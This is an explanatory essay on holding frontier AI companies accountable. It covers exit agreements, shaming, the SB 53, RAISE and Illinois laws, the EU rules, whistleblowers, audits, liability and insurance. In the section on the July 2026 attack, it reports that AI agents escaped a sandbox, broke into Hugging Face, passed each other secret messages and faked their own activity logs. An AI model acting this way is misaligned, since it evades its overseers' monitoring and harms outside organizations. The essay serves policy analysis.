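In May 2024, public exposure of OpenAI's exit agreements led the company to change its conduct within a week. Until then, it had asked departing employees to agree never to criticize it or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, which they had already earned and which could be worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left that April, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's net worth.

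On May 17, just after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned, the journalist Kelsey Piper described the terms in Vox. Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it. On May 22, Piper published company documents that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' equity. Altman had signed some of them in April 2023. His signature made his explanation much harder to accept, though it doesn't prove he had read the relevant clauses.

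The next day, OpenAI told former employees it was releasing them from their promise not to criticize the company, except where it had made the same promise to them. It also confirmed that it would not cancel their vested equity.

Almost everything favored a quick reversal. The terms were in writing, so OpenAI couldn't dispute their contents. Its current employees had a strong reason to care, because they would all leave one day and had money at stake. Piper's reporting also linked the terms to a named executive, who had to answer for them personally. OpenAI lost very little by dropping the terms, since by its own account it had never used them to take anyone's equity, and no rival gained an advantage. In the earlier formula, *D* was large and *K* was close to zero. The opposite is true of delaying a major model, because *K* may run to billions of dollars and outsiders often can't tell whether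 the delay was needed.

The reversal also left other restrictions in place. In June 2024, a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements still stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Public exposure doesn't always make companies drop even their non-disparagement terms. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers say Meta is actively enforcing such an agreement, two years after OpenAI gave up its own.

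### The penalty on candor

Critics can quote executives who admit that AI could kill everyone, a risk executives avoid by keeping quiet. For example, the computer scientist Cal Newport responded to Hubinger's reply to Coxon with a post titled *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Plaintiffs have also begun to quote executives' warnings in lawsuits against their companies.

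Some of this anger is reasonable. Someone who believes an industry has more than a one in ten chance of killing everyone, and keeps working in it, should expect hard questions. But a researcher at another lab may be doing equally dangerous work and have said nothing. If critics attack only those who admit the danger, others will learn to keep their estimates private, and the public will know less. Coxon said this was already happening. In the post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that many executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private.

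The index offsets this a little. Its reviewers marked Mistral down partly because its leaders downplay the risks of frontier AI, and they criticized Chinese companies that leave such questions entirely to their government. Critics could also help offset it by asking every developer the same questions and reporting a refusal to answer as prominently as a frightening answer.

### Safety reputations and rivals

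As critics of safety-washing argue, a well-regarded safety team can reassure the public and recruits, so that a company and its executives face less disapproval for building dangerous models. That goodwill can last for years after managers stop listening to the team.

Disapproval can also do the most harm to companies that have promised the most on safety. Axios and The Philadelphia Inquirer both found Coxon's resignation more striking because Anthropic presents itself as the responsible lab. A similar resignation from xAI would have surprised few people, since the index's reviewers found no evidence that the company had a meaningful safety team. Disapproval is useful when it makes a company keep its promises, but it also gives other companies a reason to promise less.

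Competition makes it more expensive for a company to act on criticism. Suppose delaying a model by three months would lose a company $2 billion in sales, mostly to a rival, while releasing it on time would cost $300 million in lost staff and goodwill. The company would release it on time, even if its chief executive found the criticism painful. If every rival had to wait too, customers would have no better model to switch to, and the delay might cost the company less than $300 million. Public pressure for a rule that binds every company can therefore achieve more than the same pressure on one company.

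### Whether shaming hardens attitudes

Some people who share the critics' fears think that shaming AI executives is a mistake. Someone who feels under attack tends to defend himself, spend more time with people who agree with him, and stop listening. The criminologist John Braithwaite made a related argument in *Crime, Shame and Reintegration* (1989), distinguishing disapproval of an act, which leaves the offender a way back into the community, from stigma, which treats the offender as a bad person and can push him toward other outcasts. An executive whom safety researchers treat as a murderer may take advice only from investors and fellow executives.

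Executives can also mistake disapproval for a publicity problem. In September 2026, Altman blamed some of the public's unease on the industry's failure to explain the benefits of AI, saying it had "done a terrible job of this on the whole." An executive who sees disapproval this way may respond to falling trust with more advertising and not change how the company trains its models.

Altman's own record is the best evidence that public shaming can change an executive's behavior. After he was publicly embarrassed in May 2024, he apologized and ended the practice within days. Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk all moved toward a slowdown in September 2026, during the heaviest criticism the industry had yet faced. The attack on Hugging Face had given them other reasons to do so, but the criticism evidently didn't prevent it. Shaming can also work without persuading the executive, by influencing a researcher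 who is considering a job offer or a legislator who is deciding how to vote.

A company's most conscientious employees are also the first to feel shame, and they may leave, while colleagues who don't feel it stay and take over their work. Critics make this worse when they condemn everyone at a lab. If they instead condemn a particular decision and say how to correct it, worried employees have something to ask for, and the executive has a way to recover his reputation by agreeing.

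## Disclosure laws, outside checks and protection for staff who report

Critics can condemn a decision only if they know about it, and until recently AI companies controlled almost everything the public was told. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to tell the state about certain incidents. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union has its own rules.

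### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

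SB 53 applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover how the company sets capability thresholds, protects unreleased models from theft, uses outside assessors, and decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The developer must publish any materially changed version within 30 days, with a justification. When it releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and describe how far outside evaluators were involved.

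SB 53 also covers internal deployment. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public can't obtain these summaries. SB 53 doesn't entitle the office to the full assessments, so the office depends on the company to summarize them fairly.

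Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Only large developers face a penalty, of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

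### New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses nearly the same definitions but sets a much shorter deadline. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. It therefore can't postpone the deadline by delaying a formal finding.

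Large developers will fund a dedicated office in New York's Department of Financial Services. They must register with the office, name contacts to answer its questions, and get its agreement to send their internal-use summaries less often than every three months. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Legislators had proposed up to $10 million and $30 million, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version also dropped requirements for outside audits and protections for whistleblowers.

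Illinois kept both in SB 315, which its governor signed on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The bill, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same 72-hour deadline and maximum fines as New York's law. Developers must report incidents to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. The act takes effect at the start of 2027, but its framework and audit requirements don't begin until January 2028.

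### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach that level, which can be before training ends. It must then test the model, reduce its risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay.

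A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that follow it send the Commission's AI Office a safety report on each model before release. They report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and other serious harms within 15. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to obey the act but can show compliance in another way.

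The European duties apply mainly to models on the EU market, so a prototype that a company uses only for its own research may not be covered. EU law therefore covers internal deployment less well than the American state laws do, although its penalties are far larger.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
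| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Internal deployment | Confidential summaries to the state | Confidential summaries to the state | Confidential summaries to the state | Mostly outside the rules |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

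### Whether OpenAI had to report the July attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was the first serious test of SB 53, which lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model count only if they cause death or injury, and the attack hurt nobody. Actual harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but no published estimate puts the damage near the $1 billion threshold.

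The remaining kind, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. SB 53 excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". This exclusion applies only to tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore overstates the exclusion in saying that it expressly rules out the kind of test OpenAI was running.

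The agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Faking logs looks a lot like deceiving the company that reads them. It is less clear whether the attack showed a "materially increased" risk of a billion-dollar disaster. The agents had escaped control and carried out a cyberattack without supervision, both of which are on the statute's list of dangerous behavior. Dario Amodei also later warned that a similar swarm might soon do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A lawyer could reasonably have argued that OpenAI had to report.

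California's officials disagreed. At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services agreed that the attack did not meet the threshold, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). He said the state's knowledge of the summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had come from voluntary disclosure. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in almost the same words, so their shorter deadline would make no difference if their officials read the definition as California's do.

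If the definition had covered the agents' behavior, the deadline would have mattered a great deal:

| What OpenAI knew | 15 days later | 72 hours later |
|---|---|---|
| June 27: staff found agents using a message board | July 12, during the break-in | June 30 |
| July 5: responders found agents controlling an internal service | July 20, a week after the break-in | July 8 |
| July 20: staff linked the agents to Hugging Face | August 4 | July 23 |

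Under a 72-hour rule that covered the earlier events, the state would have received a report before the break-in began on July 11. OpenAI publicly admitted its role on July 21, so it would have met either deadline if the period had started only when staff made the link to Hugging Face.

An early report might not have prevented the attack, because the California office can't order a company to stop a test. But someone at OpenAI would have had to write a short account of what the agents were doing, and the leaders who handled the July 5 problem might then have learned about the message board their colleagues had already seen.

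A spokesperson for the California office told Mission Local that legislators never meant companies to report every security problem to the state. Leaving out trivial faults is sensible, but legislators could require a short report whenever a model gains unauthorized access to another organization's systems, or reaches the internet from a test that was supposed to be isolated. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and a state office should be able to read that many short reports.

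Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the hearing that SB 53 left "gaping holes". State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. That bill, which was vetoed, would have required yearly outside audits, a way to shut models down, and incident reports within 72 hours. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 but asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the attack, The Next Web reports in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

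Confidential reporting also loses one of the main benefits of disclosure, which is that other developers can check their own systems for similar problems. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the August hearing that her company had searched about 141,000 of its test logs because of what OpenAI had revealed. It found three cases in which its models had broken into real organizations. A report that OpenAI had sent only to the state would not have prompted that search. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish only anonymized, combined information about incidents, once a year from 2027.

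### The fines against revenue

California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which OpenAI, with annualized revenue of about $40 billion, takes in about every 13 minutes. New York's and Illinois's $3 million fine for a repeated violation equals about 40 minutes of revenue. For a person earning $100,000 a year, the equivalent fines would be $2.50 and $7.50.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of roughly $400 billion in 2025, so it takes in $1 million in less than a minute and a half. Even the $30 million that New York's legislators first proposed would have been less than an hour's revenue.

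The EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual revenue would be about $1.2 billion for a company with revenue of $40 billion, and $12 billion for Alphabet. Few companies would treat either sum as an ordinary business expense. The Commission uses the previous financial year's revenue, so the maximum for a fast-growing company like OpenAI would be somewhat less than 3% of its current annualized revenue.

An attorney general could allege many violations at once, but California would have to prove 400 of them to reach 1% of OpenAI's annualized revenue. The state fines are therefore too small to make a company delay a profitable model. However, a court's finding that a company had lied about catastrophic risk would alarm its customers, and investors could use evidence from the lawsuit in much larger claims.

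### Auditors and government testers

None of the three states sends its own experts to test a model. Illinois comes closest to an independent check by requiring each large developer to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The company still chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement that failed at the credit rating agencies before 2008.

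The auditor will have a right to all materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can make auditors read documents on its premises and stop them from taking copies or notes. The auditor will still have much better access than outsiders had after the July attack, when OpenAI limited METR and Redwood Research to 18 days of activity and excluded its own investigation from their review. An Illinois auditor couldn't accept such limits if it needed the missing material to judge compliance.

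Auditors under the Illinois act will check whether a company has followed the act and its own framework. A company with an undemanding framework could therefore pass easily, and auditors can't halt a release. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The act also requires auditors to assess how the company has designated and "empowered" the senior staff responsible for its controls. If auditors take this requirement seriously, the public may finally learn whether a safety officer can overrule a chief executive or only advise one.

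Specialists at two government institutes, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models for dangerous abilities and ways around safeguards, usually under voluntary agreements with the developers. In 2025 the US center found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that an attacker could have combined to take over a user's session, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. At the August hearing, Guru cited the UK institute's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview as one of the ways Anthropic knew the model was unusually good at hacking.

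These institutes can find problems that a document audit would miss, and they own no shares in the companies. But they see only what a developer agrees to show them, often shortly before a planned release, and they can't block that release. An institute may also worry that publishing too harsh a report would jeopardize its access to the next model.

An executive order of June 2026 provides for a federal review of frontier models, but this review is also voluntary, so it can hardly stop a developer. It may still be useful when a company wants the government's help, for instance in judging whether a model could aid a foreign military, because federal agencies know things about such threats that a private company doesn't.

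The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed in November 2026, adds a promise of outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, but Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not. The Next Web reported that the agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Signatories can decline testing they consider inappropriate without breaking the agreement, and it gives no inspector a right of access.

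The European Commission has the strongest powers. It can demand documents, evaluate a model directly, and order a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. But companies don't need its approval before they release a model, and withdrawing a product in Europe wouldn't stop a training run in California. None of these outside bodies clearly has the power to prevent the kind of test that led to the July attack.

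### What a company selling shares must disclose

Companies that sell shares to the American public face a stricter rule about honesty. They must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describing the material factors that make the investment risky. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

Anthropic's 2026 registration statement is unusually candid by this standard. It warns of extinction and describes who controls the company, but it doesn't make clear who would make the final decision to release a dangerous model. An investor would need to know that to judge how well the company can control the risks it describes.

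Securities law encourages companies to be candid about dangers, because investors who were warned will find it harder to sue. It also encourages long lists in which remote and likely threats can look much the same, and it doesn't require companies to reduce the dangers they list.

A company can also mislead investors by describing something as merely possible when it has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet on this ground, because the company had warned about possible privacy failures without revealing a flaw it had found in its Google+ social network. An AI developer whose models have broken into other organizations would therefore take a legal risk if it told investors only that this might happen.

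Investors can sue over a material falsehood or omission in a registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. They can recover the fall in the share price, up to the offering price. If a company sold $20 billion of shares and their price fell by 10% when a false claim about safety came to light, investors could seek up to $2 billion, which is 2,000 times California's maximum fine for one violation.

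The chief executive and directors can also be held personally liable. Their defense is to show that they investigated carefully and had good reason to believe the statement, which gives them a personal reason to question their safety staff before signing. Willful deception is a crime with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The SEC can also suspend a misleading registration statement, which would stop the sale of shares but not the training of a model.

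### Why ordinary whistleblower law fell short

An employee who knows that a company has lied to investors can report it to the SEC, which forbids companies from using confidentiality agreements to prevent such reports. If the report leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the employee may receive 10% to 30% of the money. Until recently, an employee who knew only that the company was doing something dangerous had much less protection.

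Most American whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct. California's general law, for example, covers employees who reasonably believe that their employer has broken a statute or regulation. In 2024 no American law required a model to meet a safety standard before a company trained it. A researcher could therefore have strong evidence that a project endangered thousands of people and still have no violation to report. If the researcher told outsiders anyway, the company could fire the researcher and perhaps sue for breach of confidentiality.

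Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this argument in June 2024, in an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. OpenAI had already dropped its non-disparagement terms under public pressure, but the signatories wanted commitments that didn't depend on another scandal.

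The signers asked companies to stop forbidding criticism about risk, to support open criticism, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization. They also asked companies not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. They accepted that staff should still protect trade secrets. The request about going public was the most controversial, because an employee would have to judge when the other channels had failed, and someone who judged wrongly could expose confidential work needlessly.

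### What SB 53 protects

SB 53 met part of this demand. It protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if those activities are legal. The company can't punish the employee for reporting the danger or enforce a contract that forbids such reports.

A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. Someone who uses it receives a monthly update on the investigation. Officers and directors see the reports at least once a quarter, except for reports that accuse them personally, so a chief executive who receives a warning this way will find it hard to claim ignorance later.

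The burden of proof favors employees who sue for retaliation. Once they show that their report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action anyway. This standard would be hard to meet with vague complaints about an employee's attitude.

But the California Legislature limited these protections to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A pretraining researcher such as Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, might well fall outside that group, as might an engineer who discovers an escaped AI agent while repairing a server. Contractors and former employees don't clearly qualify either.

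SB 53 helps other staff indirectly by giving developers new legal duties, because any employee can report violations of those duties under California's general whistleblower law. An engineer who can't use the special protection for reporting dangerous conduct could still report that the company had ignored its published framework or misled the public about a test.

An employee's protection also depends on whom they tell. SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate. It doesn't list journalists, outside safety researchers or even the state office that receives incident reports. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, the researchers whom OpenAI fired in autumn 2026, had asked for clear rules on working with outside safety organizations, which SB 53 largely fails to provide. Excluding journalists is easier to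 defend, since a report to a newspaper might reveal how to copy a dangerous model. But California didn't provide the last resort that the letter's signers wanted for staff whose managers and regulators do nothing.

Illinois's protections are similar and cover reports to its emergency management agency. The New York State Senate left whistleblower protections out of the final RAISE Act, but the state's general labor law already protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whether or not it is illegal. That law also covers former employees and many contractors.

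In Congress, Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors across the industry who report dangers from AI to their managers, regulators or Congress, and would stop companies from removing those protections by contract. Congress has not passed the bill, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

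### Paperwork without safety

Disclosure laws may produce documents without making anyone safer. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote in its analysis of SB 53 that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose. A company could publish a weak plan, follow it and face no penalty. At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. When she asked whether the state's portal had received any reports, Snow described the state's contacts with OpenAI and Anthropic but didn't give a number.

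Publishing a plan has some value on its own, because rivals, journalists and employees can compare the company's conduct with it. SB 53 also makes breaking the plan punishable. The Future of Life Institute found that several companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, so the laws have changed what companies write.

Disclosure laws may also encourage companies to promise less. A firm commitment to pause now carries a legal risk that a phrase like "may consider pausing" doesn't. Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause in February 2026, the month after SB 53 took effect. It cited competition, and there is no evidence that the law influenced it, but any company's lawyers would notice the incentive. Legislators could counter it by requiring some minimum promises, such as naming a person who can stop a dangerous test.

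### Secrets and security

Developers also worry that disclosure will expose trade secrets or help attackers, which is a serious concern for some incidents. OpenAI (2026) said its agents had reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that many companies use to store software packages. Publishing the details before anyone had fixed the flaw could have led to more break-ins.

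The state laws already make large allowances for this. Companies can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, though they must describe what they removed and keep the original for five years. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from public records requests. Even the Illinois officials who enforce the audit requirement are guaranteed only a redacted audit report.

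These allowances probably go too far. Companies have good reason to keep a flaw secret until it is fixed, but a fix usually takes weeks or months, and the laws set no date after which the public may read an incident report. A state could publish each report after a fixed delay and make the company justify any part it still wanted to withhold. Other developers would then learn enough to search their own systems, as Anthropic did in July.

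### Conflicting state rules

The remaining complaint is that every state will write different rules. Levi and colleagues, lawyers at Skadden, describe an "emerging patchwork". The White House has tried to discourage state AI laws by threatening lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. Some Democrats also prefer national rules. Ro Khanna, a California congressman, told Mission Local after the attack that he didn't regret opposing SB 1047 and that federal regulation would be better.

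The three state laws on catastrophic risk are largely consistent so far. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm analysis, calls them substantially harmonized and says they have created a de facto national standard. They share most of their definitions, and a company can usually comply with all three. A developer that reports within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline, and one audit for Illinois can cover a framework that the developer uses everywhere. The extra registration forms are a small burden for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

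A good federal law would still be better, since a state without such a law is protected only because it happens to share a market with California. When Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315, he said Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", according to Capitol News Illinois. All three states let their officials accept federal incident reporting in place of their own if it is at least as strict, though Illinois also requires the federal rules to include equivalent audits. The three leading bills in Congress in early December 2026 would leave stronger state laws in place. A weaker federal law that overrode the states would give companies a single set of rules, but it could also cancel the Illinois audits before the first one begins.

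## Lawsuits, liability and insurance

A court can make a developer that took a dangerous risk compensate the people it hurt, which an auditor can't do. It can also order the developer to stop. The most important legal grounds for AI accidents are negligence, strict liability and public nuisance.

### Negligence, strict liability and public nuisance

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. A plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell short of it, and thereby caused them actual harm. American judges often explain reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Under this formula, a company should take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the damage it would cause. An AI developer could argue that nobody foresaw what its model would do, or that a criminal who misused the model was the real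 cause. Many courts also refuse to compensate people who had no prior relationship with the defendant for purely financial losses, which would exclude many victims of a large cyberattack.

Under strict liability, the plaintiff doesn't have to prove carelessness. In a product case, the plaintiff must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. In a case about an abnormally dangerous activity, such as blasting with explosives, the plaintiff must show that the activity caused the harm and remains highly dangerous even when done carefully. A company like Hugging Face would struggle to sue over the July 2026 attack as a product defect, because an internal test involves no sale. It would have to persuade a judge that testing a hacking model is abnormally dangerous in the way that blasting is.

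A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as the use of a road or a river. Usually a government sues and asks the court to make the defendant end the nuisance. The government can sue before anyone is hurt, so public nuisance is the most promising of the three grounds for a suit over a catastrophe that hasn't happened. But courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends. California cities and counties sued makers of lead paint for public nuisance, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product.

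The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI on all three grounds in June 2026 over ChatGPT's effects on its users. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists ten counts, including two for negligence, two for product liability and one for public nuisance. Florida also sued Sam Altman personally, alleging "utter disregard for the risk to human life". The state is seeking damages, the company's profits and up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). By November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm from its chatbot, Boone reports. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model. These cases will show whether courts accept the legal theories, but they concern injuries for which OpenAI could afford to pay damages.

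### Why liability deters too little

Suppose a precaution costs *c* and lowers the yearly chance of a disaster from *p*₀ to *p*₁. If the disaster would do harm worth *H*, society gains from the precaution whenever

*c* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *H*.

A company can't lose more than it has. If its assets are worth *A*, and it considers only its own money, it will take the precaution when

*c* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × min(*H*, *A*),

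where min(*H*, *A*) is the smaller of the harm and the assets.

Suppose a precaution costs $4 billion and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 2% to 1%. Society saves an expected $10 billion, far more than the precaution costs. But a company worth $200 billion can lose no more than that, so it saves only an expected $2 billion and declines. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof because it can't pay the full damages, which leaves it with too little reason to avoid them.

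In this example, the company would need at least $400 billion in assets before the precaution paid for itself. Google's parent, Alphabet, is worth far more than that, so liability should give it a stronger incentive to take precautions than it gives a startup doing equally dangerous work. But a company's market value overstates what victims could collect, because much of it reflects expected profits that would vanish after a disaster. A large company can also put risky research in a subsidiary with few assets, and courts usually don't let victims collect from the parent company.

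The formula leaves out executives' consciences and their fear of dying in the disaster. It also leaves out the possibility of a government rescue, which would further weaken the incentive. These factors could matter a lot, but none of them increases the amount of money a court could award.

### Strict liability and punitive damages for near misses

Several scholars want strict liability for the most dangerous AI work. Victims would no longer have to reconstruct decisions made inside a company that holds nearly all the evidence. A developer would also have a reason to look for precautions that no court has thought of, since it would pay for every accident whether or not a judge found it careless. Careful companies should have fewer accidents to pay for, which weakens the usual objection that strict liability punishes them. A better objection is that strict liability does not change *A*, so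 the company in the example still saves only $2 billion and still declines.

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way to address this problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a model causes a small harm that could easily have been enormous, the court would add punitive damages based on the larger risk the company had taken. The court would therefore collect damages for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens, while the company still exists and can pay.

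If near misses are 25 times as common as catastrophes, the company in the example has a 50% chance of a near miss each year without the precaution and a 25% chance with it. A catastrophe would leave $800 billion of harm uncompensated, so the court charges a twenty-fifth of that, $32 billion, for each near miss. The precaution then saves the company an expected $8 billion in punitive damages, on top of the original $2 billion. The total equals the $10 billion expected benefit to society, and the company takes the precaution.

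Juries would have to guess at probabilities on which experts disagree enormously, but the guesses wouldn't need to be accurate. An award of just over $8 billion, a quarter of the ideal sum, would be enough to make this $4 billion precaution worthwhile.

Existing law is a bigger obstacle. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said they should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. If a near miss did $10 million of damage, Weil's approach would call for punitive damages of 3,200 times the compensation. Weil accepts that legislatures may need to change the rules. Even if they did, the threat of a multibillion-dollar penalty would give a company a strong reason to hide its near misses, and some catastrophes may happen without a near miss first.

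### Compulsory insurance

A legislature could also require developers to insure themselves against catastrophes. The insurer's money would then be at stake along with the company's. If the insurer charged careful companies less, those companies would gain from precautions that wouldn't be worth the money if only their own assets were at stake. In the example, $200 billion of cover would bring the total at stake to $400 billion, the point at which the precaution breaks even.

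Insurance can also make people careless because someone else pays for their accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers reduce accidents by more than moral hazard increases them. Insurers can price each customer's cover according to its risk, require a deductible, inspect its work, fund safety research, and refuse cover to a company that ignores their conditions. But they also have a record of underpricing risks to win customers, and some have encouraged policyholders to comply only on paper or hide information.

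Trout argues that insurers can help most where market pressure does little to make companies careful. Customers will abandon a product that injures them, which gives its maker some reason to be careful, but they have much less reason to leave a company whose test might hurt strangers. Liability alone is also a weak deterrent in such cases, because the loss may exceed the company's assets and founders who have never seen such an accident tend to be overconfident.

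Trout proposes a narrow insurance mandate covering only catastrophic risks, which ordinary policies tend to exclude. A single specialized insurer would cover the few leading developers, so they couldn't shop around for the insurer with the least demanding inspections. Ideally it would be a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, because each developer would then pay for the others' accidents and want them to be careful. Trout would forbid companies to meet the mandate through a pure captive, an insurance subsidiary that covers only its owner. He works for an AI insurance company, which has an obvious interest in such ideas but did not fund the research.

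Nuclear power is the closest precedent for insuring against catastrophic AI risk. American reactor owners must carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund, which together would provide about $16 billion after an accident. Owners also formed a mutual insurer that considers safety inspections when setting premiums. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff are pessimistic about applying this approach to AI, because insurers have struggled to make companies improve their cybersecurity.

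Anthropic warned investors in its first IPO filing that losses from a catastrophe might exceed insurers' capacity or expertise (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). In an amended version, filed on November 10, it said the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite the risk. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) adds that the company had promised some counterparties unlimited compensation, and that its insurance had not fully covered a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. If insurers did not fully cover that settlement, they are unlikely to cover a trillion-dollar loss.

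This is a serious problem for a scheme that relies on premiums. If insurance covered only the $16 billion available for a nuclear accident, the precaution in the example would save the insurer just $160 million a year, so even a discount equal to the full saving would fall far short of the precaution's $4 billion cost. The power to refuse cover would be much more effective. If a company couldn't legally train a large model without insurance, an insurer could insist on a precaution however small the discount. That would give an outsider something close to a veto, which no auditor or government tester in the United States has.

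A mutual insurer owned by the developers might hesitate to use that power, since its owners would pay for the precautions. Legislators could reduce this conflict by giving independent directors control of the insurer's safety standards. They would also need to decide who pays if the insurer runs out of money, because a promise of government help would bring back some of the carelessness that insurance was meant to reduce.

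### Personal duties on directors and executives

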